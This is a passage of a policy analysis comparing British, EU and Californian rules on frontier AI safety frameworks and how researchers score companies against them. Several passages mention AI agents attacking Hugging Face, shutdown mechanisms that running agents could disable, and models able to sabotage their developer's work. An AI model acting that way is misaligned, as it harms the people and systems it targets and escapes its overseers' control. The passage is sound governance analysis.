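Suppose a company approves a plan on 1 February for a 120-day training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, starting on 1 March at a steady rate. The better reading is that the notice is due by 15 February, before training begins, because a company that has reserved the computers already knows the model will cross the threshold. If the two weeks instead ran from the actual crossing, after 40 days on 10 April, the notice would be due by 24 April. Under the EU Code, the company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the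 Commission and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market.

The European notice can therefore arrive as early as the British one, and it is mandatory. It contains much less, because its purpose is to establish that the model falls under the rules. The provider does not have to argue that the training run is safe.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the British advice, although a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 came close. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training and to send the state a copy when they first created it and again within ten business days of any change. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents, but this does not show that they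 objected to this requirement or that their opposition is why SB 53 lacks it.

### The performance indicators in the EU drafts

The original plan for the EU Code had three levels of detail: commitments, measures and key performance indicators (KPIs). The KPIs were meant to provide evidence of compliance with the commitments, according to LexisNexis' *EU GPAI Code* (2025). The second draft, from December 2024, included preliminary examples of KPIs and described some as quantitative and others as more qualitative.

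In that draft, which the European Commission published, the experts explained the intended use with a formula. If a company finds that its model has capability X, it puts in place mitigations Y, tracked by indicators Z. In a hypothetical example not taken from the draft, if a model is good at finding flaws in software, Y might be restricting its strongest functions to vetted customers, and Z might be the share of customers with access whom the company had vetted. A measure tied to a severe risk could have had several indicators, and smaller companies could have had lighter ones.

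The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, contained no KPIs, and the drafters told readers not to expect any in the final version. They explained only that the draft "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". They said their general aims for the draft were to streamline, clarify and simplify the Code and to add essential details. The number of commitments specific to the most capable models fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final chapter, partly because the drafters merged some of them.

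Some of the content remained. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* found that the drafters had moved some indicators into the main text of the copyright measures. The final safety chapter also contains a few checkable numbers, such as five random samples from each relevant evaluation and a review of access to model weights every six months. But Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* concluded that the final Code had less detail on risk frameworks and put more weight on general principles.

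The sources cited here do not establish whether companies lobbied for the removal of the key performance indicators (KPIs). Companies had opportunities to do so, since the drafters held workshops for providers and received 336 submissions on the second draft. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting groups, warned that the third draft had moved further from the AI Act's spirit of transparency and protection of fundamental rights, but this criticism does not establish who wanted the KPIs removed. A statement in the drafters' voice on artificialintelligenceact.eu mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in the safety chapter but does not connect either with the KPIs.

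The second draft also raised a reasonable technical concern about the indicators, which was that companies might satisfy one without achieving its purpose. If the indicator were the share of reported jailbreaks fixed within 30 days, a company could improve its score by accepting fewer reports. A written account gives the AI Office more context and is harder to manipulate, but officials have to read and judge each one, and two companies' accounts may have no figure in common. Keeping a few indicators alongside the written accounts would have been better than removing them all.

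### SB 1047's full shutdown

The British paper advised companies to prepare to withdraw a model quickly if people were seriously misusing it. They would decide in advance who could approve a withdrawal and how quickly it had to happen, and would hold practice runs. SB 1047 would have made a similar capability a legal requirement before training began. A developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which covered the training run, the model and all derivatives under the developer's control.

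The June 2024 version would also have required companies that rent out large enough computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train a covered model. A court could have ordered a full shutdown, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, not models that others had downloaded. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed this, assuring open-source developers that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". This suggests that some people feared the requirement. But Governor Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing the bill concerned which models it covered, and no document considered here shows that objections to the shutdown duty kept it out of SB 53.

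The EU Code only partly replaces the shutdown requirement. Signatories must assess the risk of people losing the ability to shut a model down, and must withdraw or recall a model from the market where necessary, but the Code does not expressly require them to build and test a shutdown mechanism. Removing a product from sale is also a different task from stopping hundreds of agents that are already running, as OpenAI's were when they attacked Hugging Face. To stop them, a developer needs to know where every copy is and have a way to shut them all down that the agents cannot disable.

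## What greater specificity means for grading companies

Since 2023, researchers and advocacy groups have scored AI companies on their safety policies, mostly from published documents. The later government texts give these graders more elements to look for and, in places, more exact tests to apply. However, outsiders cannot easily check much of what these texts require, such as a company's ability to shut down every running copy of a model. Much of the new material also goes into reports that only officials receive.

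### What a grader can see

Paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments commits each company to be publicly transparent about how it carries out the first six paragraphs. A company may withhold information that it judges would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. It should still share the details with trusted actors such as its home government, "as appropriate".

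Under the EU Code, officials can read far more than the public can. Signatories give the AI Office their unredacted framework and a report on each model under Measures 1.4 and 7.7, also without redactions. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes summaries of these documents only if, and as far as, necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It may leave out anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The Code does not define "necessary", so a signatory could publish nothing and argue that no summary was needed.

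SB 53 is much better for the public, who can see a large developer's framework and a summary of its risk assessments. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It may redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, so a grader can at least see where the gaps are.

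California's ban on false statements also covers a large developer's claims about complying with its own framework, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. In 2023 a grader had only the company's word for such claims. Now a large developer in California risks a penalty if such a claim is materially false.

The elements that are newest since Seoul are often the hardest to see:

| Element | What the public can see | What only officials receive |
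|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria and safety margin | An EU summary, if the signatory finds one necessary | The full reasoning, in the EU report on the model |
| Loss of control | The approach in a Californian framework, and a summary of the assessment on release | The EU risk analysis, with samples of test results |
| Internal use | The approach in a Californian framework | Confidential summaries in California, and part of the EU report |
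| Incidents | Combined, anonymised information from California once a year | The incident reports themselves |

A zero on a public scorecard can mean that a company does nothing or that it publishes nothing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public information up to the end of 2024, and eleven of them scored zero on the security of model weights. The paper acknowledged that a company might have good reasons to keep quiet about its security, and that only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly. It still counted silence as failure because the companies had made their promises in public.

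Counting an element as missing when outsiders can't check it rewards disclosure, which is a reasonable aim, but it can mislead a reader who takes the score as a measure of safety. A fairer scorecard would mark such elements as "not visible" and give a range. A company with five visible elements out of ten, and three more that nobody outside the company can check, would score between 5 and 8.

### Early checks against government texts

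Within days of the British paper's publication in October 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' policies with it in a rapid review for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They divided the paper into 42 practices. A group of 15 researchers gave a company two points if its policy met a practice, one if it might, and none if it did not, and at least two people checked each score separately. Anthropic got 82 percent of the available points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75 percent each, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48.

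The graders judged how clearly a company's policy matched each practice, not whether the practice would work, so the grades mainly show whether the policy included the practice. All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", and the graders suspected that its wording was too broad or vague. None let outsiders examine its training data or had prepared to withdraw a misused model quickly. Practices that every company meets, or that none does, provide some information about the industry but don't distinguish one company from another.

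The UK Government had also written that companies were "best placed to determine" which practices applied to them, so a low score did not show that a company had broken a promise. Meta lost most of its points on security and monitoring misuse, which are hard to reconcile with its policy of letting anyone download its models.

A company's grade depends heavily on the standard used. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, judged that none of the company policies was "close to adequate", although some were importantly better than others. This is compatible with Anthropic's 82 percent, because the Leverhulme graders measured policies against the government's list, while MIRI measured them against what it thought the danger required. MIRI also found the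 list incomplete because it lacked independent risk assessments.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, designed a way to grade quality. Their seven criteria fall into three groups, which correspond roughly to the three outcomes in the Seoul commitments:

- Effectiveness is whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it.
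- Adherence is whether the company will in fact follow it.
- Assurance is whether outsiders can confirm the other two.

The rubric divides the criteria into 21 indicators. One is an adequate safety margin, which the British paper had suggested and the Seoul text had left out. Graders give each criterion a letter from A to F, and an A means any further improvement would be marginal. They could use a survey, a series of expert discussions and regradings, or an audit with access to the company's confidential information. The rubric's sample grades are for invented frameworks, so it doesn't rank real companies.

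Alaga and his co-authors advised against a single overall grade, because good marks for transparency should not make up for a framework that would fail to contain the risk. For anyone who wants one, they suggested multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, each with its own weight. Multiplication rightly lets one very low score pull down the whole product, but the weights would not change the ranking, because they would multiply every company's product by the same number. A grader who thinks effectiveness matters most would have to use an exponent instead, for example by squaring the effectiveness score.

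### The same twelve frameworks, counted and scored

By late 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, and two organisations had read all of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine elements, including thresholds, weight security, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development, and records which policies include each. METR took the elements from the policies themselves and added passages from the EU Code and SB 53 for comparison. The survey does not grade the policies, but counting the entries in its table shows that they contain 89 of a possible 108 elements (nine for each policy), or 82 percent.

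*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same companies' frameworks, and the median score was 18 percent. The researchers, from SaferAI, adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not from a government text, although they noted that some criteria resemble provisions of the EU Code. A framework scores between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, depending on how fully it addresses that criterion, and "we may consider" earns less than "we will".

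Stelling and her co-authors say their method checks whether elements are present, so a company could set its thresholds far too high and still score well for having them. But the method also measures detail and firmness, which makes it much finer than a yes-or-no count. The table compares the two and adds a third set of grades for the companies that have one.

| Company | Elements in METR's table (of 9) | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute's framework grade, 2026 |
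|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | – |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | – |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | – |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | – |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | – |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | – |

Six companies have all nine elements, so they all get the same score on a simple count. On the finer scale, the best of the six scores nearly twice as high as the worst. G42's third place calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclosed.

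Some of the lowest scores were on matters that the EU Code now covers. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and the median score for mitigations against loss of control was 6 percent. A framework combining the best provision any company had written for each criterion would score 54 percent. Much of the gap therefore comes from companies not adopting provisions that a competitor has already published.

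The third set of grades comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. The index covers nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and a company survey. Seven outside experts grade each company in six domains, and the institute averages their grades. The index uses government texts mainly in indicators of whether a company has taken up the Seoul commitments, the EU Code and a G7 reporting scheme. Another indicator covers serious incidents and notices to governments.

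The experts judge how good a framework is rather than whether one exists, and some of the results are odd. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework, yet each received a D- in that domain, only one step below xAI, which has published one. The Future of Life Institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. Mistral received an F. As a signatory of the EU Code, it could in principle satisfy the AI Office with an unpublished framework, which the experts could not have graded. Mistral also did not answer the survey.

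### One framework, three scores

A hypothetical company framework illustrates the effect of a longer and more exact list. The list has ten elements. Six come from the Seoul commitments: thresholds, mitigations, evaluation, weight security, governance and publication. The other four are acceptance criteria with a safety margin, loss of control, internal use and incident reporting. In its framework, the company covers the six Seoul elements and promises to report incidents, but sets no deadline for doing so.

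| Element | What the framework contains | Presence | Half marks for vague wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | A tier at 40 percent of a suite of hacking tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigations | "Appropriate safeguards" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Evaluation | "Regular" testing | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight security | A review of who has access every six months | 1 | 1 |
| Governance | "Clear responsibilities" | 1 | 0.5 |
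| Publication | Each new version online within 30 days | 1 | 1 |
| Acceptance criteria with a margin | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Internal use | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Incident reporting | "Prompt" reports | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 7 | 5 |

With its wording unchanged, the company scores 6 out of 6 against the Seoul elements alone and 7 out of 10 against the longer list. Its score on the longer list falls to 5 out of 10 if a grader gives full marks only where two readers would agree on whether the company had kept its word.

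A grader using the British paper in 2023 could have given the company 7 out of 10, because the paper already included all ten elements as options.

The credit given for vague wording, such as half a point, can determine which company ranks higher. Suppose a rival covers all ten elements, but only vaguely. If a vague element earns c points, the first company scores 3 + 4c and the rival scores 10c. At c = 0.5 both have 5 points. At 0.6 the rival leads 6 to 5.4, and at 0.4 it trails 4 to 4.6. A grader should therefore publish the credit given for vague wording and show whether a small change in it would alter the ranking.

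### When the law requires every element

SB 53 requires a large developer to address nine of the ten elements in the example, all except acceptance criteria with a margin. The EU Code covers all ten, although it requires publication only where necessary. A company that complies with either would therefore score 9 or 10 on a presence check. The invented framework would break California law if its owner were a large frontier developer, because it omits internal use.

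A presence check will then mostly show which laws apply to a company. The six-way tie in METR's survey, from before SB 53 took effect, suggests that this had begun even while frameworks were voluntary.

A presence check is still worth doing for companies that have published nothing, because for them the yes-or-no answer matters most. Stelling and colleagues counted six Seoul signatories that had not kept their promise to publish a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The check also takes little work, and lawmakers can use it to see which elements companies leave out when nobody requires them. For the largest American developers, though, it now works better as a condition for being graded than as the grade.

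### Scores that fall because the list changed

A longer list can make a company look worse in a year when it improved. Suppose the invented company added its incident process in 2026. It would score 6 out of 6 on the Seoul elements both before and after, and rise from 6 to 7 out of 10 on the longer list. A newspaper that compared its earlier score on the Seoul elements with its later score on the longer list would report a fall from 100 percent to 70 percent.

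Something similar may explain part of a widely reported decline in openness. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic ranking of what companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. But the 2025 edition also added indicators on data and monitoring and graded some companies for the first time, including xAI, which scored 14. Companies may well have become more secretive, but the two averages alone cannot show by how much.

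Grading companies can keep grades comparable by dating their standard and rescoring old documents whenever it changes. Stelling and her colleagues kept their criteria fixed while xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks, so they could attribute the lower scores on some criteria to the revisions. The Future of Life Institute carried over 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two, both in a domain on current harms, so its framework grades are easier to compare over time than its overall grades.

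The documents also need dates. Anthropic's 34 percent is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, so the score does not apply to the current policy.

The best argument against a fixed standard is that it can become outdated. A grader who had kept to the Seoul text would still be ignoring loss of control after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Publishing two scores solves this, though it takes more work. The score on the old list allows comparison over time, and the score on the new list allows comparison between companies. Graders who cannot rescore every document could rescore those of a few companies and report how much the scores changed because of the new list alone.

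### Whether exact wording makes graders agree

Exact wording ought to help graders agree, because they have less to interpret, but the evidence from grading itself is thin.

Wang and colleagues provide the only useful measurement of agreement between graders. They turned the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. The two agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, before the whole team discussed the rest. The team named ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement, along with differences in how much detail the companies had published.

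Some of the 75.6 percent agreement would be expected by chance. The average company met about 53 percent of the indicators. If two scorers each awarded points at random at that rate, they would agree in 0.53² + 0.47², or about 50 percent, of cases. The actual scorers achieved roughly half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance: (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51. Wang and her co-authors call their agreement substantial, but 0.51 is moderate by a common convention for this statistic, Cohen's kappa.

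Meta received the point for the commitment to "protecting children" because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Another reasonable scorer could have refused the point, and the commitment is too vague to determine which score is right.

This is a single rate for a text whose wording was often vague, so it cannot show that exact wording would have done better. That claim is plausible but unproven. A direct test would take little work. Two groups of graders could read the same company documents, one looking for "robust security controls" and the other for a review of access to the weights every six months. If exact wording helps, graders in the second group should agree with each other more often.

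Graders could also publish more about their disagreements. The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether a C reflects seven similar opinions or a wide split. Confidentiality may make experts more willing to criticise a company, but the institute could publish the spread of grades without names.

A scorecard limited to questions with clear answers would leave out much of what an expert would want to know. Two graders will readily agree on whether a company reviewed its access list in the past six months, but they may disagree about whether a determined thief could steal the model, which is the more important question. Alaga and his co-authors regarded some of the subjectivity in their rubric as deliberate, because nobody yet knows exactly what a high-quality framework contains.

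### Weak content and ticked boxes

A company can write a vague framework even when the statute is precise. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach, and a company could write that it "assesses catastrophic risk from internal use through periodic expert review and applies mitigations as appropriate". That sentence would get full marks from a grader checking only whether the required element is present, but it would commit the company to very little.

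xAI and Google DeepMind have both made parts of their frameworks weaker or vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's February 2025 version committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. The August version replaced this with "we may notify" and dropped the commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace of AI progress, and later replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates". A yes-or-no count would barely register these changes, because both companies still had thresholds and safeguards. Both made the changes before SB 53, which penalizes broken commitments, took effect.

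Graders who judge quality are more useful in California than a longer checklist would be, because the state's law sets no level of safety and leaves readers of the published document to judge its quality. Alaga and colleagues distinguish rules-based regulation, in which a regulator checks whether a company has the framework that the rules specify, from goals-based regulation, in which the regulator judges whether the framework keeps risk acceptable. The EU Code is closer to the goals-based approach, and the AI Office can make that judgement from the full text.

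One weakness of exact lists is that a company can tailor its policies to meet every item without changing what it actually does. For example, it could review access to its model weights every six months, as the list requires, by having a manager approve the same names in five minutes.

Companies can copy testable wording from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a public-domain template based mainly on the EU Code. Its cyber tier, for example, begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The template also goes beyond the Code in places. For instance, it has the company disclose publicly that a model has become capable of sabotaging its own developer's work, even if the company never releases the model.

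METR warns that the mitigations in its template may not be sufficient, that the text may not fully comply with the Code, and that it does not necessarily represent METR's ideal. The template also leaves the tier for harmful manipulation blank for the company to fill in. A company that copied the template and filled in the blank carelessly would do well on almost any presence check. The template is still useful because it saves a small developer months of drafting, but a grader should give little credit for borrowed text unless the company can show that it uses the text.

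Vague lists do not prevent box-ticking and may make it easier. In the study of the White House commitments, every company earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum because all of them belonged to the same government consortium. The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated images and audio, partly because companies that made no image or audio models automatically got full marks. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84 percent. The indicators would have been more exact and harder to satisfy by accident if they had excluded companies to which they did not apply.

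Exact items are also quick to check, which leaves graders more time for the difficult ones. Graders can prevent some of the gaming that the EU drafters feared from their indicators by keeping some questions open and choosing them afterwards. For example, a grader could pick one past model and ask the company to show how it applied each step of its framework to that model, which the company could not prepare for by copying a template.

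### Grading adherence or results instead

A different reply is that graders should spend less effort on documents and more on what companies do. A framework is only a promise, and companies can break it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. In their study, a careless company with a well-written framework would score higher than a careful company with a thin one.

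Grading companies on their results instead would reveal little, because serious harm is rare enough that a clean record is weak evidence of care. Suppose a careful company has a 1 percent chance of a serious incident each year and a careless one has a 5 percent chance. One year without an incident raises the odds that a company is the careful one by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, and five such years raise them by a factor of about 1.23. Tripling the odds would take about 27 clean years, and both companies would have changed greatly by then.

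Smaller incidents and near misses happen more often and would be more informative, but most reports of them are confidential. The public record also depends on which companies disclose their failures. OpenAI chose to describe the failures of a model it had paused, and a grader who deducted points for that would discourage OpenAI's competitors from making similar disclosures. The Future of Life Institute's indicator on major incidents partly avoids this problem because it also covers how companies handle harm.

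Adherence is a better target than results because a grader can check it every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Alaga and his colleagues made it a separate category, which asks, for example, whether a named person is responsible for carrying out the framework and whether the staff involved have the time and money they need. Outsiders can seldom answer such questions, so the rubric allows for audits. From 2028, the annual audits in Illinois should provide some of the evidence. If the published versions are detailed enough, graders could use them for companies that operate in other states as well.

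An adherence score is seriously flawed on its own because a company can raise it by promising less. Suppose a developer makes ten commitments and keeps eight, for a score of 80 percent. If it then deletes four, including the two it broke, and keeps the other six, its score rises to 100 percent even though it does less for safety than before. This danger is real, since the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

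A grader therefore has to score both how strong a developer's commitments are and how well the developer keeps them, and publish both scores. In this example, the developer's second-year entry would show perfect adherence alongside the loss of four of its ten commitments, so readers could see why adherence had improved.
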